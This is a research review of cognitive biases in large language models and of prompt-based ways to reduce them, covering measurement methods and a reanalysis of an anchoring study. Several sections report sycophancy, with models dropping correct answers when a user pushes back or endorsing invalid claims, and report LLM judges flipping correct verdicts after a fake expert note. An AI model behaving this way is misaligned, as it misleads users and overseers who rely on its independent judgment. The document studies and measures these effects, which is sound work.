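# Debiasing large language models without retraining: how well prompting-based mitigations work

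## Cognitive biases in language models and what a prompt can change

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The model writes by adding a token to the text and repeating the calculation. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed, and on the prompt, which is the text the model receives. In a chat product, the prompt usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the product's operator, followed by the user's messages. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, including the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation and the part of the current answer it has already written.

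Anything in the context window can affect the next token, including material irrelevant to the question. A price mentioned in passing may shift an estimate, and so may the order in which a user lists two candidates. Developers can try to remove such effects by changing the weights. Most users reach the model through an app or a paid interface and cannot change the weights, so they can only try to debias it through the wording of the prompt, what it leaves out, and how many times they send it.

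### What counts as a cognitive bias

The term "cognitive bias" comes from psychology, where it means a regular departure from sound judgment rather than an occasional slip. In a language model, it is a systematic shift in answers caused by a feature of the prompt, called the cue, that should not affect them. To detect the shift, a tester asks the same question with the cue and without it (the control condition) and compares the answers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a bias is a reproducible departure from a correct answer that can be computed. The looser definition also applies when nobody knows the right answer, as with many of the questions people bring to a model, because a tester can still compare the two versions.

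Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes a test in which a model chooses what percentage to allocate to some purpose. In the anchored version, the prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%, and a biased model then gives a higher figure than it would have otherwise. Framing is an effect of wording. For example, a model may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. An order effect occurs when swapping the order of two products in a list changes which one the model prefers.

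Other cues are social. A model may give more weight to a wrong answer if the prompt attributes it to a professor. A majority's preference can have the same effect, and *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) tests for this with a line stating that 80% of people prefer one of two responses. In the simplest case of sycophancy, a model drops a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. A model shows hindsight bias when it rates a patient's death as more foreseeable because it knows that the patient died.

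Deciding whether a feature *should* affect the answer requires judgment. A professor's opinion is evidence on many questions, and a house's asking price is some evidence of its value. Sycophancy is the hardest case because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

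Social bias means treating people differently based on race, gender or another group trait, whereas a cognitive bias can distort an answer about a used car or a budget. Some researchers test the two together. Huang and colleagues, for example, include ambiguous stories about people from different groups. A biased model gives the stereotyped answer instead of replying that the story doesn't give enough information to answer the question.

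### Where the biases come from

Experiments on many models have firmly established that these biases exist. Their origin is less clear, and the most common explanation is still a conjecture.

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. In post-training, the developer tunes the base model to act as an assistant, first on example answers to instructions and then, usually, on human judgments about which answers are better. The conjecture concerns pretraining. People anchor and follow the crowd, and their writing reflects this, so a model that learns to continue that writing may pick up the same shortcuts. Huang and colleagues and Sumita and colleagues both offer this explanation as background to their experiments, but neither group tests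 it.

Itzhak and colleagues examined whether models' bias profiles group more by base model or by instruction-tuning data. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating every combination with three random seeds. They then scored each tuned model on 32 biases. The profiles grouped more by base model, though neither grouping was tight. On a standard clustering measure with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. Tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

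This is good evidence that bias profiles take shape largely before tuning, at least in small models from 2024 and earlier. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture about human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training text, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Itzhak and colleagues call the mechanisms "underspecified". Tuning also plays some part. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found three biases to be stronger in instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the later experiments, though, which compared three biases, tuning raised all three in T5 but moved two of them in the opposite direction in OLMo.

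Some order effects may come mainly from how models are built, not from patterns in human writing. Nearly all current models are transformers, and most use a causal mask, which lets each position in the text draw only on the positions before it. Early tokens therefore influence everything that follows. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that the mask alone produced a bias towards the first position in small trained networks, although position patterns in the training data also shaped the result. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives a U-shaped pattern of influence from the mask and two other standard components, with the middle of a long text counting least. Neither paper settles whether the same mechanism explains a preference for the first option in a short list.

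The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models are trained to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer tunes the language model to score well with it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues formally that if the comparisons reward answers that match the user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and tuning the language model on those scores can amplify agreement even with false premises.

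The data only partly support the argument's premise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded responses in three public sets of human preferences. The preferred response was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This margin was often largest where the user's claim was valid, but not always. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the users of an open website, and slightly negative in a set that sampled annotators across five countries. These figures do not fit well with a general human taste for flattery.

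Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the competing accounts. They compared 13 open models at successive stages of training and found that two kinds of deference arise at different stages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving in during a conversation came mostly with post-training. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held with low confidence. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and read a single answer letter, so they do not cover models that reason at length before answering.

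### Where a prompt can intervene

The techniques differ in the point at which they act:

- An instruction about the cue. An ignore instruction tells the model to disregard a named cue, such as a figure in the question. A bias warning names the bias and asks the model to avoid it.
- Reasoning before the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its steps first. In principle-based prompting the model states general principles for the task, or receives them, before it turns to the case.
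- Revision after the answer, or reflection, in which the model reviews what it has written and corrects it.
- A changed question. The user's "I'm sure this contract is fine" becomes "Is this contract fine?"
- A removed cue. Someone deletes the anchor or the opinion, and a blinded copy, meaning a fresh call to the same model, answers without having received it.
- Several answers combined. The user asks with the options in both orders, or asks for several estimates, and then compares or averages the results.

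The alternatives are fine-tuning, which alters the weights through further training, and activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations while it runs.

These techniques differ in how much computation they need. An added instruction takes one line and works with any format. Asking for reasons lengthens the output, and reordering the options means asking the same question several times. In their survey of earlier work, Sumita and colleagues found that existing methods either suited only certain biases or needed long inputs, long outputs or repeated calls.

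Removing a cue may also work better than telling the model to ignore it. Yao and colleagues found that a control sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it, "One of the listed options is B," raised the probability of B in every model they tested. On a large multiple-choice test, its effect ranged from half to all of the effect of a professor's statement that B was correct. An instruction to ignore a cue leaves the cue in the context window and may well repeat it. Yao and colleagues did not test such instructions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

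Adding text to a prompt can also worsen bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A product that stores facts about its users may insert such a profile without the users noticing.

### The human research behind the prompts

Several of these prompts began as instructions to people. The central experiment on anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974). Participants watched them spin a wheel of fortune, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and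 Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. That explanation is now disputed, and the later paper *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* proposes discarding its current version.

If people adjust too little, a warning might lead them to adjust more. Wilson, Houston and colleagues tested this on 408 students in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996). Students in the anchoring groups copied down an arbitrary ID number, compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then estimated how many physicians were listed. The warnings differed in timing and content. Some said only that numbers in one's head can influence later answers, while others also gave the direction of the effect or pointed to the ID number. None of them removed the anchoring. Students without an anchor guessed 219 on average. Three groups were warned before the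 comparison that a large number would push their estimates up, but they still averaged between 487 and 539.

The warnings did have some influence. When the experimenters falsely told students that large numbers *lower* estimates, the students' estimates averaged 641, so people corrected in whichever direction the warning indicated, but they did not know how much to correct. According to Wilson and colleagues, a person can correct a bias successfully only if they are aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response. A warning can make people aware of a bias and tell them its direction, but rarely its size.

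Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, found that warnings reduced anchoring when people had produced the anchor themselves, for instance by starting from the freezing point of water to estimate that of vodka. Warnings did not help when the experimenter supplied the anchor, which is the closer parallel to a number in a prompt.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their judgments more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

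Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, applied the idea to anchoring outside the laboratory. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked what it was worth. Half of the experts first had to give reasons against the suggested price. Among these experts, estimates were 347 marks higher after the high price than after the low one, compared with 1,043 marks among the rest. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and counterarguments bring to mind facts that don't. Giving counterarguments is easier than correcting after a warning, because people don't need to know the direction or size of the distortion.

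Their second study, with 31 students and supposedly random anchors, qualifies the result. Arguments for a high or low value moved estimates in that direction, whichever anchor the student had seen. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups did not shrink significantly within any type of argument. Counterarguments therefore seem to offset the anchor's effect with a separate one, which can be too strong. When the arguments opposed the anchor, students with the high anchor gave lower estimates than those with the low one, although each group had only about ten members. Mussweiler and colleagues also note that considering the opposite can make an accurate judgment worse.

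Researchers have used some of these instructions on models with little change. Sumita and colleagues, for example, took theirs from research on paid online workers, and one asks the model to answer "while being aware of order bias". An instruction may not affect a model the way it affects a person. Written counterarguments enter the context window and can affect the tokens that follow, which resembles Mussweiler and colleagues' account of human memory, but only by analogy. Withholding the cue is also much easier with a model, because a user can ask the question in a new session that leaves the cue out, while the mechanics could not forget the price they had just heard.

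## How to measure a bias and the effect of a debiasing prompt

Psychologists usually need a different group of people for each version of a question, but a tester can give both versions to the same model in separate sessions. In this paired design, the bias on an item (one question or scenario) is the difference between the model's two answers. Anything that makes one item harder than another affects both answers, so it largely cancels out.

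### Building a fair pair

The two versions should differ only in the cue. Deleting a sentence that contains an anchor also shortens the prompt and removes anything else the sentence conveyed. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, keep the sentence in both versions. Their anchored prompts begin with an irrelevant statement about the number on a slot machine. The control prompts replace that number with a string of Xs that has the same number of tokens. Every version offers the same nine answer options, including both anchors. They averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options, so a preference for a particular letter or position could not be mistaken for anchoring.

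Answers also vary from call to call, because models normally pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Some testers set it to zero, which makes the answers almost repeatable but gives only one answer per wording. Others keep it higher, ask each version several times and compare the averages.

### The main scores and what they miss

The psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the anchoring index in 1995. As *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes their procedure, 53 students first estimated 15 quantities without an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates became the low and high anchors for another 103 students. The index is:

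anchoring index = (median answer under the high anchor − median answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means people adopted them completely. The wheel-of-fortune experiment gives an index of (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports that Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean of 0.49, and its own online experiment found 0.61.

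The index depends on how far apart the anchors are. If a tester spaces them ten times as widely and the gap between the answers only doubles, the index falls to a fifth, although the anchors now move the answers more. Taking the anchors from unanchored estimates, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did, keeps them within a plausible range. The index also doesn't show which anchor moved the answers, or whether either answer was right. For that, the tester needs an answer given without an anchor and, if possible, the true value.

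Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, adapted the index for models. They asked each question 100 times with each anchor, dropped the highest and lowest 15% of answers, took the absolute value of the index and capped it at 1. Taking the absolute value stops positive and negative results from cancelling out, but it also counts a model as anchored when its answers move *away* from the anchors. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. This cut-off is a poor guide to mitigation because a prompt that lowers the index from 0.41 to 0.39 removes the question from the count, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.45 can leave the count unchanged.

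For a single irrelevant number, Huang, Bie and colleagues used relative error instead:

relative error = average of |answer with the anchor − answer without it| ÷ |answer without it|

This measure gives the size of the change but not its direction, and it becomes very large when the answer without the anchor is close to zero. It also includes ordinary variation between calls. If a model's answers to an unchanged question have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, two answers will typically differ by about 23% of the mean even without an anchor. Huang, Bie and colleagues set their cut-off at a relative error of 0.2, although they also required a significant difference and trimmed extreme answers.

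Many biases have no numerical anchor, so testers often use a scale of numbered options. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, defines a signed bias score:

s = k × (mean option with the cue − mean option without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction people's answers typically do. If a model's average answer on an 11-option scale moves from 6.0 to 7.5 in that direction, s is 0.15. For choices between named options, Itzhak and colleagues describe a similar score, the share of times the model chooses a target option with the cue minus the share without it.

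The signed score shows a bias's direction and size, while its magnitude, |s|, shows only the size. Across seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Kraishan found an average score of +0.16 for anchoring but −0.34 for framing, so the framing cues moved answers strongly in the opposite direction to people's. Averaging the two gives about −0.09, which would make the models look nearly unbiased. A tester who treated any decrease in the signed score as progress would also count a prompt that pushed framing further below zero as an improvement. Using the magnitude avoids both errors, but even an unbiased model then scores slightly above zero, because random differences between calls don't cancel out in absolute values.

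*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses another score that runs from −1 to 1. The score is the difference between the two answers' distances from their reference values, divided by the larger distance. This makes different scales comparable but can exaggerate small shifts. If the answer without the cue equals its reference value, the score is 1 or −1 whenever the other answer differs from its own reference value, whether by one step or ten.

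When answers are simply right or wrong, testers count flips, meaning answers that change when the cue appears. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, separate two kinds:

harmful flip rate = items right without the cue but wrong with it ÷ items right without it

helpful flip rate = items wrong without the cue but right with it ÷ items wrong without it

One study tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task and that can run code or inspect files to check. The biasing cue was a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict, always the opposite of the one the judge gave without the note. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

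A flip rate misses shifts too small to change the verdict, and it includes some flips that the cue did not cause. If a judge passes a borderline piece of work on 80% of calls, two calls will disagree 32% of the time even without a cue. Brown and colleagues reduced this noise by taking the majority of three calls for each version, but in this example two such majorities would still disagree about 19% of the time. A tester can measure this background rate by comparing two sets of answers given without the cue.

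Position bias needs a score of its own, because there is no version of a list without an order. Huang and colleagues, in *CogBias*, use:

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of answers choosing the first option − 0.5|

A score of 1 is supposed to mean no position bias, but this holds only for questions with two options. Many of the questions had more, and random choice would have picked the first option only 36.8% of the time. A model choosing at random would therefore score 0.74, while one that chose the first option half the time, well above chance, would score 1. Replacing 0.5 with the chance rate for each question would fix this. For choices between two items, Huang and colleagues use a clearer measure: they ask each question in both orders and count how often the model picks the same position both times.

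### Why a debiasing prompt needs its own control

The scores above measure a bias. Measuring the effect of a debiasing prompt requires adding it to the version without the cue as well as the version with it, because an instruction such as "think carefully and be fair" can change a model's answers even when there is no cue.

In an invented example, a model marks an essay out of 100, and the cue is a note that an earlier marker gave the essay a low mark. The tester then adds a bias warning to the prompt.

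| | Mark without the note | Mark with the note | Effect of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Prompt with a bias warning | 76 | 66 | −10 |

The warning raised the mark given with the note from 60 to 66, but only because it raised marks in general, and the note still lowers the essay's mark by 10. A tester who looked only at the marks given with the note might conclude that the warning had removed most of the bias, so the tester must also run the warning without the note. The change in bias is the effect of the cue with the debiasing prompt minus its effect without that prompt, and here that difference is zero.

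A debiasing prompt can shift a model's results overall. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran each of their prompts with and without the cue and found that a warning raised both scores but left the gap between them almost unchanged. Similarly, in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt asking for reasoning lowered the likelihood of hiring by 15% in one comparison and 26% in another, although the aim was to reduce the difference between men and women without otherwise changing the results.

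Some published comparisons lack this control. Huang and colleagues measured judgment biases by how often a model's answers with a cue matched its answers without the cue. They scored the debiased answers against the same no-cue answers, which the model had given without the debiasing instruction. Agreement fell by 4.4 percentage points, and they concluded that the instruction had backfired. The instruction may have strengthened the biases, but it may also have changed answers whether or not a cue was present, and the design cannot separate these two effects.

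Their largest improvement was for position bias in opinion questions, where position independence rose by 40.5 points with the debiasing prompt. However, the debiased version told the model that the options were in random order and also shuffled them, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the statement alone.

Kraishan's test of a prompt meant to reduce anchoring has the same gap. The prompt told models to restate every number in the question before answering, and the controls lacked this instruction. By contrast, *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), which studies how a biased message from the user affects later answers, collects both the control and the treatment answer after each kind of message.

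The anchoring index already includes much of this control if the debiasing prompt is used with both the high and the low anchor. A prompt that raises both medians equally leaves the index unchanged. The tester should still look at the answers themselves, because the gap between the medians can shrink for reasons unrelated to debiasing. For example, if a prompt makes the model give nearly every essay 98 out of 100, an earlier mark can have little effect on the score.

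### Three goals that can conflict

Even a real reduction in the gap between conditions may not be what the user wants. The user may have at least three goals: a smaller gap, an answer close to the one the model would have given without the cue, or an accurate answer.

In another invented example, a used car is worth £10,000, and a model that sees no asking price values it at £8,000. Its valuation is £7,000 when it sees a low asking price and £10,000 when it sees a high one. A prompt that produces £8,000 in both cases closes the gap and restores the model's own estimate, but it makes the second answer less accurate, because the high asking price happened to correct the model's error. A prompt that produces £5,000 in both cases also closes the gap, but it neither restores the model's own estimate nor makes the answers more accurate.

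The gap suits a user who mainly needs consistency, for instance when comparing job candidates whose files contain different irrelevant details. The distance from the model's own answer without the cue suits a user who wants an independent second opinion. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses this distance as its measure. Accuracy usually matters most, but measuring it requires known answers, and the result depends on how often the cues in the test are right.

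Brown and colleagues added one line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, harmful flips fell from 18% to 5%, but helpful flips also fell, from 30% to 12%.

The value of that trade depends on how accurate the judge is without the note. If these rates held for other judges, the added line would improve accuracy with the note present only for judges that are right on more than about 58% of items without the note. A judge that is right 90% of the time on its own would improve from about 77% to 87%, while one that is right half the time would drop from 56% to about 54%. These figures also depend on the experiment's unusual cue, which was right exactly when the judge was wrong. A real reviewer would sometimes agree with the judge, and would sometimes be wrong when the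 judge was wrong.

Brown and colleagues attribute about a third of the helpful flips to better investigation, because the note prompted a check that the judge had skipped. In many of the others, the judge may simply have deferred to a note that happened to be correct. A test that measures only accuracy can't distinguish between the two.

### When following a cue is rational

A shift towards the cue is not always a bias, because some cues, such as a house's asking price, are real evidence. *Fooling with facts* gives a likely reason for its high anchoring index, which is that its anchors usually contained information about past values of the quantity in question.

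A simple model shows why the index alone can't settle the matter. Suppose that someone forms an estimate by averaging their own guess with the anchor, giving each a weight according to its reliability:

estimate = (1 − w) × own guess + w × anchor

The weight w is close to 0 for someone who knows the answer and close to 1 for someone who knows nothing but trusts the anchor. If the person trusts a high and a low anchor equally, the difference between the two estimates is w times the difference between the anchors, so the anchoring index equals w. An index of 0.49 could therefore reflect a bias, or a reasonable judgment that the anchor is about as informative as the person's own guess.

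In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026), Bose reran classic psychology experiments on language models. A model may have seen the original experiment and its results in its training text, a problem called contamination, so each experiment used both textbook material and new material with the same structure. For anchoring, the textbook version asked about general knowledge and the new version about invented commodities.

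The median anchoring index of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was exactly 0 on the general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented quantities. These results held whether or not the model was told that this was a study of anchoring, and whether it was assigned an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none.

In the case of the second figure, the anchor was the only information the model had about a quantity that did not exist. Bose notes that returning it may have been rational, even though it looks like extreme anchoring. On this reading, the model lacked the middle range common in people, who know something about the answer but are still partly swayed by the anchor. The experiment could not test this directly because it had no questions on which the model had partial knowledge. The medians also don't reflect the 3 to 4% of invented questions on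 which the model rejected a very small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

The useful questions for testing a debiasing prompt are those on which the model has some knowledge but is not certain. On familiar facts there was no anchoring to reduce, so even an excellent prompt would appear to do nothing. On invented quantities, a prompt could lower the index only by replacing the anchor with a number that has even less basis. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that confidence affects anchoring more than correctness does, with models resisting anchors when they were confidently wrong and yielding when they were right but unsure.

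A tester can also make the cue plainly uninformative by stating where it came from. A number shown on a slot machine is not evidence about a biological or geographical fact, so a shift towards it is hard to defend. All four small models that Owusu and colleagues tested shifted their estimates towards such a number. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average estimate moved towards the low anchor by 14% of the range of options and towards the high anchor by 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were only 6% and 2%, respectively.

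Larger models seem to discount irrelevant numbers more often. Huang, Bie and colleagues counted GPT-4o as anchored on 37% of questions when the prompt first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, but on only 13% when it mentioned an irrelevant number. This fits the idea that some anchoring happens because models treat the number in a question as a hint. However, the two tests used different questions, scores and cut-offs, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

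Following a cue is not necessarily irrational for a model, even when the tester assigned the cue at random. If a tester presents a randomly chosen score as a previous reviewer's verdict, the prompt gives the model no sign that the score is uninformative. The experiment then measures whether the model's judgment is independent of the score, which may be what the user needs.

Naming the experiment can distort a measurement too. In Bose's version of the Asch conformity experiment, scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it followed them 83% of the time when the system prompt identified the task as a replication of Asch's experiment. Two Llama models showed almost no change. A bias warning differs from this label because it asks the model to avoid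 the effect, but it also names the effect, so testers should allow for the possibility that the name itself changes the answers.

### How many items a test needs

Collecting thousands of answers from a model is easy and can make a small test look large. Asking one question 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of the bias on that question, but almost no evidence about whether another question would show the same bias. For a claim about a kind of question, the independent observations are the different questions, not the repeated answers.

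The uncertainty of an average has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between items ÷ number of items) + (variance between calls ÷ total number of calls)

Making more calls per item reduces only the error from variation between calls on the same item. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.15 between items, the standard error with five items cannot fall below about 0.067, however often the tester repeats them. Spreading the same number of calls over 50 items lowers that limit to about 0.021.

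Kraishan made 12,350 calls but used only 30 test items, five for each bias, and the statistical tests treat the items rather than the calls as the sample. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise based their uncertainty on their 20 tasks rather than their 185,271 valid responses. Even different items may not be fully independent, for example if a tester generates dozens from one template.

Significance tests on repeated calls can mislead for the same reason. With enough calls, even a trivial shift on a single question becomes significant. Comparisons that rely on p-values, such as Lou and Sun's test of prompting strategies on anchoring, can also mislead. If the bias is significant without a debiasing prompt but not with it, the prompt may still have made little difference, since the two p-values could lie just on either side of the threshold. The tester should calculate the change on each item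 and test whether the average *change* differs from zero.

This also gives a way to plan a study. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number of items is:

items needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the change ÷ size of the change to detect)²

Suppose the change in the anchoring index has a standard deviation of 0.15 across items. To detect an average reduction of 0.10, the tester needs (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.10)², or about 18 items. Detecting a reduction of 0.05 takes about 71 items, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. A small-sample correction adds about two items in each case. Before this correction, with ten calls per item for each of four versions (a high and a low anchor, each with and without the debiasing prompt), the smaller study needs 720 calls and the larger one 2,840.

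The standard deviation is an assumption and should be checked in a pilot study. If it were 0.30, even a reduction of 0.10 would require about 71 items. Comparing several debiasing prompts would require still more, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive.

Testing on a small set of items can leave a prompt's effect uncertain. Kraishan's instruction to restate the numbers lowered the anchoring score on all five anchoring items, by an average of 0.015, but with only five items the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

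## Four prompting strategies compared on anchoring

Lou and Sun (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four strategies on the same anchored questions: chain-of-thought prompting, principle-based prompting, telling the model to ignore the anchor, and reflection. They concluded that none of the four was enough. They considered a fifth strategy, showing the model both anchors at once, more promising. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which belong to an earlier generation of models. The preprint appeared in December 2024, and the *Journal of Computational Social Science* published the paper in 2026.

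### The forecasting questions

The 62 questions come from *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher's study of people playing Play the Future, a phone game about predicting everyday events. The questions cover share prices, temperatures, video views and similar quantities in mid-2018. Each question has three hints. The first is usually a relevant fact, such as last week's figure, and the other two are a low and a high anchor.

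In 42 questions the anchors are also facts, such as the lowest and highest price of a share on a recent day. In another 12 the anchors are realistic-looking predictions that Yasseri and Reher made up and attributed to the game's staff. The last 8 questions have an irrelevant first hint, such as the number of subscribers to a forum when the question is about votes for a single post.

One of the 12 expert questions is about the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on Sunday. The first hint gives the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F. The low anchor is a staff prediction of 60°F, and the high anchor is a prediction of 76°F.

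Lou and Sun gave each model the question with the first hint alone, with the low anchor added, and with the high anchor added. They ran each version 30 times at a temperature of 0.8. In their standard prompt, they asked for "an educated guess" because GPT-4 sometimes refused to make a prediction. They also told the model that the hints might not be relevant, so even without debiasing, it had some licence to ignore them.

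Excluding the questions with an irrelevant first hint, there were 162 comparisons between a high and a low anchor (54 questions on each of three models). Answers moved in the direction of the anchors in all but 11. Nine of the exceptions came from GPT-3.5, and six concerned lengths of time, such as the duration of a race. The 12 expert questions had no exceptions on any model, so Lou and Sun used them to test the debiasing prompts.

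They also concluded that stronger models are more consistently biased. Aksoy (2025), in a peer review of the preprint, objected that answers that vary less are not necessarily more biased. The results on the expert questions support this objection, because the predictions influenced GPT-3.5, the weakest model, the most. Its mean anchoring index on these questions, calculated from average answers instead of medians, is 0.93, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

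### What the prompts asked for

Three of the four strategies came from work on reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting and asking a model for general principles first had both improved accuracy on reasoning tasks. Lou and Sun describe reflection as having a model repeatedly correct its own reasoning steps. Aksoy found little justification in the paper for expecting such techniques to reduce a cognitive bias, and another reviewer, Tăbușcă (2025), asked for an analysis of why they failed. They may have failed because the model treated an expert's prediction as evidence. If so, reasoning more carefully about the evidence would not lead it to leave the prediction out.

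Lou and Sun print only the ignore prompt in full. It states that the hints contain an answer from an expert at Play the Future and continues, "please **ignore** it when you are answering the question". The prompt does not test the ignore instruction alone, because it also uses parts of two other strategies that are absent from the standard prompt. It includes the instruction to "first illustrate your principles how you obtain the answer", and it starts the model's reply with a phrase promising to answer "step by step".

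The instruction is also ambiguous. "It" could mean the expert's prediction or all the hints, including the useful first one. The same prompt also tells the model to base its guess on the information provided. Calling the prediction "an answer from a PTF expert" may even have made it more credible, since the original hints call it only a prediction. The experiment can't show whether a clearer instruction would have worked better.

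### Recalculating the results

For each strategy, Lou and Sun tested whether answers given with the high anchor still differed significantly from those given with the low anchor. They did, with very small p-values, and Lou and Sun interpret this as evidence that the strategies failed.

That test result was almost inevitable, because even a tiny gap is statistically significant when answers barely vary. When GPT-4 and GPT-4o saw only a relevant first hint, the standard deviation of their 30 answers was almost zero in 78 of 108 cases. If a prompt shrank the gap on the Ottawa question from 14°F to 0.5°F, it would remove 96% of the bias. But if the answers in each condition had a standard deviation of 0.2°F, the remaining gap would still be nearly ten standard errors wide.

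The size of the gap is more informative. The table below shows anchoring indices based on average answers, recalculated from the differences printed in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. The columns headed "without keynote" leave out one question that distorts the means.

| Strategy | GPT-4o, mean | GPT-4o, without keynote | GPT-4o, median | GPT-4, mean | GPT-4, without keynote | GPT-4, median |
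|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Principles | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Ignore | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Reflection | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The recalculation supports Lou and Sun's main conclusion. No strategy brought the mean or the median below 0.77 on either model, so with every strategy the answers still differed by most of the gap between the anchors. The means for GPT-4o also suggest, with less certainty, that three of the strategies increased anchoring.

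The question that distorts the means is how many people will present at an Apple keynote. The first hint is that 10 people were on stage in 2016. The low anchor is a staff prediction of 8, but the high anchor is the fact that 12 people were on stage in 2017. Without a debiasing prompt, the difference between the answers given with the low and high anchors was a little over half the difference between the anchors themselves. With the four strategies, that ratio rose to between roughly 0.9 and 1.5. Values above 1 mean that the answers differed by more than the anchors did.

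A model that reasons about 10 presenters one year and 12 the next may well extend the trend to 14, which would be ordinary forecasting. The ignore instruction also made no sense in the high-anchor version, which contained no expert's prediction. When this question is excluded, all four strategies do slightly better than no strategy on GPT-4, by 0.04 to 0.06. On GPT-4o, reflection does slightly better than no strategy, but the other three still do worse.

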